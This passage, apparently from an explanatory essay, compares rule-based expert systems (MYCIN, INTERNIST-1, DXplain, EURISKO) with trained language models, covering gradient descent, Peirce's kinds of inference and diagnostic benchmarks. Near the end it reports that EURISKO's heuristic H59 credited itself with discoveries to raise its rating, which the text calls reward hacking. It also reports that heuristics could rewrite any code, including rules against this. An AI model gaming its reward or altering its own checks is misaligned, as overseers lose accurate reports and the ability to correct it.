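# Hand-written heuristics and learned generalisations as sources of machine intelligence

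## Heuristics, trained weights and three kinds of inference

A computer program can behave intelligently because people wrote rules for what it should do, or because a training procedure adjusted a large set of numbers until the program gave the right answers. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s used hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. Training produced today's large language models, which generate text by predicting one word after another. Many systems use both methods.

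Hand-written heuristics contain explicit knowledge in the form of rules, facts or code that a person can read and change one item at a time. Training stores its results in numerical weights, which are much harder to read. This difference matters when someone has to repair a faulty system. It also bears on an older philosophical question about what kind of reasoning leads from limited observations to a conclusion that goes beyond them.

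### Rules of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a choice or a search without guaranteeing the right result. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist whose program EURISKO wrote new heuristics, called them "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982). He meant that heuristics come from looking back at what we have learned, and that they would have brought us to that knowledge sooner if we had had them at the start.

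To be of use to a program, the advice needs a condition as well as an action. Lenat's example of advice without a condition came from mathematics: combine any two operations and study the result. A program that follows it will combine everything with everything, and Lenat called such a maxim "an explosive" rather than a heuristic. Hence the usual form, an IF part that describes a situation and a THEN part that gives the action. One of his examples comes from ordinary life:

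IF an object is falling, THEN catch it.

This rule works for cups and keys, but Lenat pointed out that people who follow it get burned every year when the falling object is a clothes iron or a soldering iron. The rule is easy to fix by adding "and the object is not hot" to its IF part, and the other rules can stay the same.

Lenat argued that hindsight can guide future action because the world is roughly continuous, so an action that suited one situation will probably suit similar ones. He offered this as an approximation that sometimes fails. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but it misleads in topology, because the diagram will have properties that are not part of the conjecture. He pictured the usefulness of a typical heuristic as a curve that is positive over some range of tasks, often negative just outside that range, where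 tasks still look familiar, and zero far away, where the heuristic's IF part never applies.

Somebody first has to get the rules out of the experts. Lenat reported that experts, when first asked for their rules of thumb, usually deny having any or name only a small fraction of them. Human apprentices learn the rest mostly from examples, and a network learns in a loosely similar way during training.

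### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is max(0, total), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases, often together called the weights, and these determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of these adjustable numbers.

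Training typically starts from small random weights. The network produces an answer to a training example, and a loss function compares it with the right answer and returns a single number, which is larger the worse the answer is. The philosopher Pietsch describes the usual loss function for language models in *Nothing New Under the Sun*. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that did come next. The loss is about 0.11 if q was 0.9 and about 2.30 if q was 0.1. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, since the text already contains the next word.

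Gradient descent is a procedure for lowering the loss. For every weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeats the process many thousands of times or more. A setting called the learning rate controls the step size.

The goal of training is a network that generalises, which means it also gives right answers to inputs that were not among its training examples. Low loss on the training examples is not enough to show this, because a lookup table could achieve it too. Researchers therefore test the network on examples that they held back. If it does well on the training set and badly on the held-back set, it has overfitted. A learned generalisation is a regularity that a network's behaviour follows on new inputs although nobody wrote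 it down.

### The same rule, written and trained

Pietsch uses a sentence about translation: the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund". Two earlier words matter for predicting the last one. Let A stand for the presence of "dog" and B for the presence of "German". As explicit knowledge, the rule takes one line:

IF A and B, THEN answer "Hund".

A single unit can do the same job. Let x1 be 1 if A holds and 0 if it does not, and let x2 do the same for B. With both weights at 1 and the bias at −1, the unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1):

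| x1 (A) | x2 (B) | x1 + x2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the unit and the written line agree in every case. A person chose these weights with the rule already in mind, whereas training would have to find such weights from examples.

It can, as a short calculation shows. The unit starts with both weights at 0.5 and the bias at 0, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors over the four rows of the table. The unit wrongly gives 0.5 when only one input is 1, so the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The slope of the loss is 1 for each weight and 2 for the bias, so all three numbers should decrease. With a learning rate of 0.1, they drop to 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, and the loss falls to 0.24. However, the unit now gives 0.6 instead of 1 when both inputs are 1, and the second step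 raises the weights to 0.44. After a hundred steps, both weights are about 0.98 and the bias is about −0.97. The unit then gives 0.99 when both inputs are 1 and 0.01 when only one is.

Training fails in this set-up if the weights start at 0.2 and the bias at −0.5. The unit then gives 0 for every row, and would still do so if the weights were slightly different. The slope is therefore zero, so training never changes the weights or bias, although one answer in four is wrong.

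The other change keeps the first starting point but removes the row where A holds and B does not from the examples. Training now settles at weights of 1 and 0.25 with a bias of −0.25, which fit the three remaining rows. On the missing row the unit gives 0.75 instead of 0. In the translation example, this means the training text paired "dog" only with German, so the unit still strongly favours "Hund" when the target language is French. A hand-written rule, "A and B", covers the missing case without needing an example of it. Training needs examples that separate the possibilities, or a built-in preference that happens to favour the right one. Pietsch makes the same point about language models: without enough variation in the data, the wrong words can end up counting as relevant.

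The successful weights, 0.98 and −0.97, are still easy to recognise as "A and B", but such rules are harder to recognise in a large network. Pietsch notes that the weights of actual language models almost never come out as whole numbers. A larger obstacle is that a network can compute "A and B" without containing any unit that does so. Suppose one unit adds x1 and x2, a second gives 1 only for A without B, and a third gives 1 only for B without A. Half of the first output minus half of each of the other two equals "A and B" in all four rows of the truth table. Somebody who inspected the units one at a time would not find the rule, because it exists only in the way a later layer combines them.

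Now suppose that thousands of units jointly make the prediction and that each also helps predict many other words. No line of code states the rule, and editing one weight may disturb behaviour unrelated to dogs or German. People have to run experiments on such a network to find out whether it follows the rule.

### Peirce's bag of beans

The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) distinguished three kinds of inference, which he illustrated in 1878 with a bag of white beans. Each kind takes two statements as given and concludes a third.

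| Inference | Given | Concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in this bag is white. This handful came from this bag. | This handful is white. |
| Induction | This handful came from this bag. This handful is white. | Every bean in this bag is white. |
| Hypothesis, later "abduction" | Every bean in this bag is white. This handful is white. | This handful came from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. In the induction, the next bean out of the bag might be black. To illustrate hypothesis, Peirce imagined walking into a room with several bags and a handful of white beans on the table. One bag holds only white beans, so he guesses that the handful came from it. The guess is reasonable but could be wrong, because another bag may also hold white beans.

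Induction and hypothesis both go beyond the evidence. With induction, we extend what somebody has observed to more cases of the same sort, from some beans to more beans. With hypothesis, we infer a different sort of fact, in this case how the beans got onto the table, which nobody saw happen. Peirce thought hypothesis was the bolder inference.

In this early scheme, inferring a general rule from data is induction. A training run that starts from the four rows of the table and ends at "A and B" would therefore count as induction, not abduction.

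Peirce later revised the scheme. In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he said that we want an explanation when something upsets our expectations, and he called the reasoning that leads us to form a hypothesis "Abduction". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives the pattern he proposed: somebody observes a surprising fact; if a certain hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. This pattern allows the hypothesis to be a general law as well as a claim about a particular case, such as where a handful of beans came from. On this later view, abduction covers the forming of any explanatory hypothesis, deduction works out what else would follow from it, and induction tests those consequences.

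Peirce himself had trouble with the boundary. He admitted in his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) that an earlier preoccupation with induction had made him forget what was peculiar to abduction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis already appears in the pattern's second premise, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference begins. The pattern may give a reason to take an idea seriously, but it does not explain how anyone thought of it.

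### Harman's inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers now use "abduction" for something closer to what Gilbert Harman described in 1965 as inference to the best explanation, which means choosing the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a later chapter on his paper, stresses that Harman wanted to know when such an inference is warranted. It is not enough for a hypothesis to explain the evidence, because others may explain it too, and the reasoner has to be able to reject them. Harman briefly mentioned judging which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more, but he did not say how to measure these qualities or weigh them against one another.

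Harman's main claim was that a warranted inductive inference, from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs", is a special case of inference to the best explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may conclude that all elephants are grey, because that would best explain the observations. The same account applies to Peirce's beans. A handful might be white because the whole bag is white, or because someone picked out the white beans beforehand, so the inference to a white bag is only as good as the grounds for dismissing the second explanation.

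The same step, from examples to a general rule, is induction in Peirce's early scheme and may be inference to the best explanation in Harman's. Unsurprisingly, people also disagree about how to classify inference in machines. Pietsch classes the training of language models as induction. Harvey Mudd College's *Probabilistic Abduction* (2021) matches training to induction, but a trained model's classification of a new case to abduction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) denies that language models perform abduction.

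Such labels are easier to judge against particular systems, and most of what one would want to know about a system is more concrete. Did its knowledge come from an expert, a programmer, a body of examples, or some combination? What form does that knowledge have, and can anyone read it? How far does that knowledge apply beyond the cases that the system's makers or training data supplied? When the system fails, does it stop or give a confident wrong answer, as the unit did with its 0.75? Does correcting it require one more condition in the IF part, or new examples and another round of training?

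## Medical diagnosis from MYCIN's rules to language models

Diagnosis is a standard example of abduction because a physician must use symptoms such as fever, headache and a stiff neck to infer a cause that nobody can observe directly. Programmers have automated it with hand-written medical knowledge since the early 1970s. Language models now attempt it with trained weights, so researchers can compare how many of the same cases each kind of program diagnoses correctly.

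### MYCIN's rules

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work out which organisms were likely and choose drugs effective against them.

Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote MYCIN's first IF–THEN rules from what two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, told him. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, he quickly built a working prototype to show the physicians the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. The group had considered storing the knowledge as a network of linked facts, but Cohen and Axline found rules easier to understand and criticise.

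MYCIN mostly used its rules backwards. Take two simplified rules:

IF the patient has bacterial meningitis and a purple skin rash, THEN the organism may be meningococcus.

IF the spinal fluid shows certain abnormalities, THEN the patient may have bacterial meningitis.

A program that chains backwards starts from a goal, in this case finding out whether the organism is meningococcus. It looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds the first rule, which requires bacterial meningitis and a rash. The second rule can establish bacterial meningitis, so the program asks the doctor about the spinal fluid. No rule can establish the rash, so the program asks about it directly. Backward chaining gives the program a reason for each question, and MYCIN could justify its recommendations to the doctor.

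### Certainty factors

Cohen and Axline said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, and rarely claimed that it proved anything. The group therefore gave most rules a number called a certainty factor, which is positive if the rule supports its conclusion and negative if it counts against it, with 1 meaning certainty.

When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainty factors with this formula:

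CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports meningococcus with a certainty factor of 0.6 and another with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The order makes no difference, because 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. A third rule of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.9.

The conditions in a rule's IF part may be uncertain too. MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's factor. If two conditions have certainties of 0.9 and 0.8 and the rule's factor is 0.7, the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. MYCIN ignores the rule if its weakest condition has a certainty of 0.2 or less, a cut-off the group added to keep the program from following up unlikely possibilities.

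This arithmetic has some odd consequences. Ten rules of only 0.2 each combine to about 0.89, whether they rest on ten separate pieces of evidence or on one piece described in ten ways. The way a rule is written also affects the result. When A and B both hold, "IF A or B, THEN D" with a factor of 0.6 gives D a certainty of 0.6, but splitting it into "IF A, THEN D" and "IF B, THEN D", each with 0.6, gives 0.84.

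*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes a case where eight or nine supporting rules had raised the support for a hypothesis to 0.999 and a single opposing rule had a strength of 0.8. The program originally subtracted the second number from the first, which left 0.199, just below the cut-off, so one opposing rule cancelled the effect of all the supporting ones. The developers changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, which gives 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99.

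A certainty factor could also hide the reasons behind it. One MYCIN rule made the program consider the bacterium Pseudomonas in patients with burns, although several other organisms infect burns too. The physicians had given Pseudomonas extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The number therefore combined the organism's probability with the danger of missing it, and nobody could separate the two by reading the rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* criticises MYCIN's rules more generally for leaving out the underlying models of disease from which their associations between data and hypotheses derive. A hand-written rule is readable, but it may record only the last step of the expert's reasoning.

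Shortliffe himself later favoured belief networks instead, which represent how findings and diseases depend on one another and follow the laws of probability. He and Heckerman recommended them in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. MYCIN's developers had known about many of the weaknesses since 1976, but left the basic scheme alone because the program made good decisions.

### The blinded test of 1979

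The best evidence for that came from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records and made sure they included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a junior specialist, a resident and a medical student then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

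Eight outside specialists in meningitis judged all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, with a best score of 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN, three of the faculty members and the physicians who had treated the patients covered every treatable organism that the patients turned out to have.

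I would not read this as proof that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, and the judges often disagreed with one another. For one patient, four judges rejected MYCIN's recommendation of penicillin, while the other four had prescribed penicillin themselves. Still, the result shows that a few hundred written rules could match specialists on this narrow task. The test left out examining a patient and deciding which findings belong in the summary, and it did not show whether doctors would use the program or patients would benefit.

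### Pople's mechanical abduction

In *On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* (1973), Harry Pople, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, started from Peirce's account of inference. He thought existing programs relied too heavily on deduction and wanted one that could form hypotheses.

His example was a patient with chills and pain in the upper right of the abdomen. The program had general statements about what could cause what:

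- An inflammatory process somewhere in the body could cause chills.
- A disease process in an organ could cause pain in the region where that organ lies.
- An abscess is inflammatory, and the liver lies in the upper right of the abdomen.

The program works backwards from each symptom, the chills and the pain. Both searches reach the same incomplete hypothesis, that some process is present in some organ, and the program merges them. Chills require an inflammatory process, such as an abscess, and the location of the pain suggests the liver, so the program hypothesises a liver abscess. It then deduces from another of its statements that the patient may have jaundice, which a doctor can check.

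Pople's program considered a hypothesis only if it helped to explain at least two observations, and it preferred those that explained more. This was his version of Occam's razor, the principle of assuming no more than the facts require. The program also partly answers Frankfurt's complaint that Peirce's pattern presupposes the hypothesis. No statement in the example mentions a liver abscess, so the program assembles that hypothesis itself, though entirely from parts that a person supplied.

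### INTERNIST-1

Pople then worked with Jack Myers, a prominent Pittsburgh physician, on a program for the whole of internal medicine. Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that the first versions were meant to emulate his own way of diagnosing, which earned the project the nickname "Jack in the box".

The later program, INTERNIST-1, contained profiles of more than 500 diseases. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how the program scored them. Each profile listed findings, each with two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, which reflected how important it was to explain that finding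 in any patient.

For example, alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, gets 10 points if the patient has recently drunk alcohol (evoking strength 2), 4 if they have jaundice (strength 1), and 20 if a liver biopsy shows a typical protein deposit (strength 3). With all three findings, the disease scores 34 points. Most people with the disease lose their appetite, so if this patient has not, 15 points are subtracted. If the patient also has a finding of medium import that is not on the disease's profile, another 10 are subtracted, which leaves 9 points.

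Because a patient can have two diseases at once, a disease's score is of little use until the program has identified which other diseases compete with it. INTERNIST-1 treats two diseases as competitors if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and stiff joints. If one liver disease explains the first two findings and another explains only the jaundice, they compete. Arthritis explains the stiff joints, which neither liver disease does, so it does not compete with them and may also be present.

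The program settles on the leading disease once it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, whatever its absolute score. If the lead is smaller, it asks questions that could confirm the leader, eliminate several rivals or separate the top few. This is close to Harman's requirement that a reasoner be able to reject the other explanations, though Harman used no numbers. After reaching a conclusion, which it cannot take back, the program sets aside all the findings that the disease explains and starts again on the rest.

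Miller and colleagues tested it on published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which contained 43 major diagnoses. They compared its answers with those of the hospital's clinicians and of the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal:

| | INTERNIST-1 | Clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
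| Wrong but definite | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The program performed fairly close to the level of the clinicians but well below that of the discussants. The comparison overstates its ability, because the testers looked at 42 cases and kept only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in its knowledge base, and the program could not have found a diagnosis that was missing from it.

The program's most frequent error was to attribute a finding to a disease that had not caused it. In one case it attributed the patient's low blood potassium to a brain disorder due to liver failure. Low potassium can help cause that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease profile did not distinguish the causes of a disease from its effects. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

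### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

INTERNIST-1's knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work and still covered only 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a difficult case involves three diagnoses and each has a 75% chance of being in the knowledge base, all three are there in only 42% of cases (0.75³). An expert system can use only the knowledge that people have extracted from experts and the literature, put into the right form and kept up to date. Builders of these systems called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

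More labour is an expensive answer, which Lenat's later project Cyc tried for common-sense knowledge, and it does not help if experts cannot say what they know. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts normally cannot. In their account, beginners follow explicit rules, such as a learner driver's rule to change gear at a certain speed. With experience, people learn to recognise whole situations as similar to earlier ones and see what to do without applying a rule. If an interviewer insists on rules, the expert falls back on those that beginners use, and a program built from them will be competent at best.

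The builders agreed that experts struggle to state their rules, but Edward Feigenbaum, who coined the term "knowledge engineering", and others thought that practice had made the rules unconscious and that an engineer could recover them by going through cases with the expert. MYCIN's developers had given another answer years earlier, when the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked whether they were modelling how physicians think or how they ought to think. They replied that they were doing neither, and that they wanted good decisions that doctors could understand. A program may reach such decisions in a way that no expert does.

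I find the second reply stronger, since it does not depend on what happens in an expert's head.

The 1979 test supports it for meningitis. INTERNIST-1's results fit the Dreyfuses' prediction better, because the program fell short of the best human diagnosticians on a broad subject. In both tests, people had already listed the patient's findings, and noticing what matters is a large part of the skill the Dreyfuses had in mind.

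Hospitals did not adopt such programs widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) reported that few of the programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to physicians.

### DXplain against two language models

A language model learns medical regularities from text, including case reports in which doctors never state a rule, so its developers don't have to interview experts. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, still uses the older method of writing medical knowledge by hand. It has more than 2,680 disease profiles and resembles INTERNIST-1 more than MYCIN, because it ranks diseases by weighted links to findings.

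In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared a dedicated expert system with the March 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5. They used 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as they could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

The language models received the text of each case. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the research team translated into those terms every finding that at least two physicians had marked. Each system listed 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. It scored 5 points if the correct diagnosis was among the first five, 4 points for places six to ten, and so on down to 1 point for places 21 to 25. The maximum total for all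 cases was 180 points.

| | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results: right diagnosis listed | 20 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Without laboratory results: points | 79 | 63 | 62 |
| With laboratory results: right diagnosis listed | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| With laboratory results: points | 105 | 91 | 85 |

DXplain came first each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and 36 cases are too few to detect a modest difference. Laboratory results helped all three systems. Without them, DXplain listed the diagnosis in five more cases than GPT-4 did, and with them, in three more.

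The systems also missed different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis for 27 of the 36 patients, and at least one language model listed it for six of the other nine. A doctor with all three lists would have had the right diagnosis on at least one of them in 33 cases, though possibly as low as 25th place.

DXplain's mistakes were easier to trace. It ranked a torn aorta too low because its profile of that condition counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis, and it missed another disease because that disease's profile lacked a finding. Someone can correct either profile, just as they can add "and the object is not hot" to Lenat's rule. The language models had no such entries to correct. They could also give different answers to the same case, and Gemini stopped answering halfway through until the researchers reworded their request.

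A few features of the study favour DXplain. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes it, physicians read the cases for it, and its knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses. Feldman and colleagues also did not judge the rest of each list or test whether the lists would help a doctor. A list of plausible causes does not show how a model arrived at it, so Floridi and colleagues can grant that the output looks abductive while denying that the process is.

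### Newer models, and people who use them

Later studies have tested stronger models under conditions closer to practice. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used 304 cases from the same journal series that had supplied INTERNIST-1's test. The diagnostician starts with a short description and has to ask questions and order tests, as MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 did. A system in which OpenAI's o3 model played a panel of doctors diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, against an average of 20% for practising physicians. However, the physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. The cases were also unusually hard, so the study could not show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a minor complaint.

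People can make poor decisions even when the model they consult gives good answers. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, draws a related distinction between retrieving medical knowledge and reasoning reliably in a clinic. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. The participants imagined their symptoms, and the models were older than o3, so the gap may differ for real patients using current systems.

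Clinicians may benefit more from such a tool. Korom and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked some clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible errors. Independent physicians who reviewed records of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study.

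## EURISKO, a program whose heuristics wrote new heuristics

Lenat pointed out in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) that the knowledge acquisition bottleneck is worst in young fields that have no experts to interview. He wanted a program that could explore such a field and work out its own concepts and heuristics. His first attempt, AM, found concepts but could not write heuristics. Its successor, EURISKO, wrote some with a good deal of human help.

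### AM's search for mathematical concepts

Lenat wrote AM at Stanford for his doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976). An earlier program of his had written one particular piece of software perfectly and could do nothing else. As the journalist George Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat decided that a known target had made the task too easy, so he gave AM no target at all. It started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics for exploring concepts and judging how interesting they were. Simplified, three of the heuristics were:

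- IF a concept is new, THEN look for examples of it.
- IF a concept has few examples, THEN try a more general version.
- IF an operation is interesting, THEN study its inverse.

AM found the natural numbers, then derived addition from union and multiplication from addition. The inverse of multiplication gave it the divisors of a number. In Johnson's account, a heuristic for finding extreme cases then led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM next restricted addition to primes, examined the sums and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat (1977) reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour.

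After about 200 discoveries, AM began to find fewer good concepts. It defined numbers that are both odd and even, and other concepts with one example or none. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% at first to less than 10% later. Lenat suspected the heuristics, because he had written them for sets and AM was now working on number theory. In terms of his curve of usefulness, AM's discoveries had taken it outside the range where its heuristics helped. He tested this idea by adding some new heuristics, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

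### Heuristics stored as units

Lenat's next idea was to treat heuristics as one more kind of concept, so that a program could explore and improve them as AM had explored sets. He conceived EURISKO in 1976 and explained its design in *EURISKO* (1983). The program stores each concept as a unit, which is a record with named slots. This is part of the unit for a weapon in a war game that EURISKO later played:

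| Slot | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon type, defensive weapon type, physical game object | The classes to which the weapon belongs |
| Worth | 100, at first 500 | How useful the weapon is on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400, at first 500 | How useful the unit has been to EURISKO |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person or heuristic that made the unit |

A heuristic is a unit too. Its IF part is spread over several slots, including IfPotentiallyRelevant, which contains a quick test, and IfTrulyRelevant, which contains a slower, stricter one. Its THEN part has separate slots for making conjectures, defining new concepts and printing messages. Other slots record how often the heuristic has run and how well it did.

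This shared format lets heuristics work on heuristics. One of EURISKO's rules is "IF an operator has often succeeded, THEN try to generalise it". The operator can be multiplication or another heuristic, so EURISKO doesn't need a separate body of rules about rules.

### One pass through the loop

EURISKO keeps its tasks on lists called agendas, in order of priority, and each task comes with reasons for doing it. Lenat describes how the program dealt with a heuristic called H12:

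1. H12 had a long record of use, so the rule about successful operators put a new task on an agenda: generalise H12.
2. Before starting on a task, EURISKO checks whether the reasons for it still hold. If its priority drops below that of the next task, the program puts it back and tries the next one. The task of generalising H12 eventually came up.
3. EURISKO gathered the heuristics that apply to concepts of this kind. One of them found that H12's quick test joined its conditions with AND, and replaced the AND with OR. This created a new heuristic, H12′.
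4. EURISKO kept records of how H12′ performed. It passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it passed the strict test no more often and saved hardly any time. The program deleted it.
5. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in any IF slot, another prohibited generalising any IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot.

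Most of these prohibitions were bound to be too broad, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of the rule about IfPotentiallyRelevant slots.

Lenat had called heuristics "compiled hindsight", and in this case EURISKO derived a heuristic from its own mistake. A single failure was consistent with several general lessons, so EURISKO needed further trials to choose among them.

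### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player in the game's fleet tournament had a budget of a trillion credits to design and build up to 100 warships, under rules that filled well over a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters, such as armour, fuel and engines, with roughly ten possible values each, so no computer could try all the combinations.

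Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, and gave EURISKO a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new one, and looked for differences that might explain the result. From these differences it proposed many general design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It discarded the rules that earlier battles contradicted. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. EURISKO could use its simulator to produce a missing case, whereas the single unit in the "Hund" example had no way to do so when its training data lacked the decisive row.

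The battles also showed that a ship with enough armour was invulnerable to energy guns. Almost all ships therefore soon had that armour, and the program lowered its estimate of the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100.

By the tournament of July 1981, EURISKO had changed the starting fleet almost completely. Most human players still entered about twenty fast, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. That left EURISKO with 81 ships against 15, and after three more exchanges it had 46 against 1.

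The fleet also contained a tiny, very agile ship that no normal enemy could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a lifeboat that the winners could not destroy, round after round. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that he could always withdraw his other ships behind this one for repair and then start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

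Some of the fleet's strengths came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledged that such finds had little to do with real naval warfare. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

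The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs. Many of EURISKO's specific design rules became useless, but a more general one still worked: the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, and it won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

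EURISKO ran for about 1,300 hours, mostly overnight. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%, and added that "neither party could have won alone".

This division of credit is an impression, since nobody ran the program without Lenat's corrections. He reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one other entrant arrived at something like the same design without EURISKO. The wins are still good evidence that the combination of Lenat and EURISKO worked, because Lenat had never played the game and the designs he credits to the program beat those of experienced players.

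### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat could not see why at first. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO raised the worth of heuristics that had led to good discoveries, so H59's rating rose although it had found nothing. AI researchers now call such behaviour reward hacking.

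Adding a rule against this behaviour might not have worked, because EURISKO's heuristics could change any of the program's code, including that rule. Lenat finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

Another faulty heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the program had written. EURISKO had written this one too, and happened to delete it early on, which solved the problem. Letting heuristics change other heuristics makes such accidents possible. Nothing similar could happen in MYCIN, whose rules drew conclusions about patients and did not rewrite one another.

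### The dispute over why AM worked

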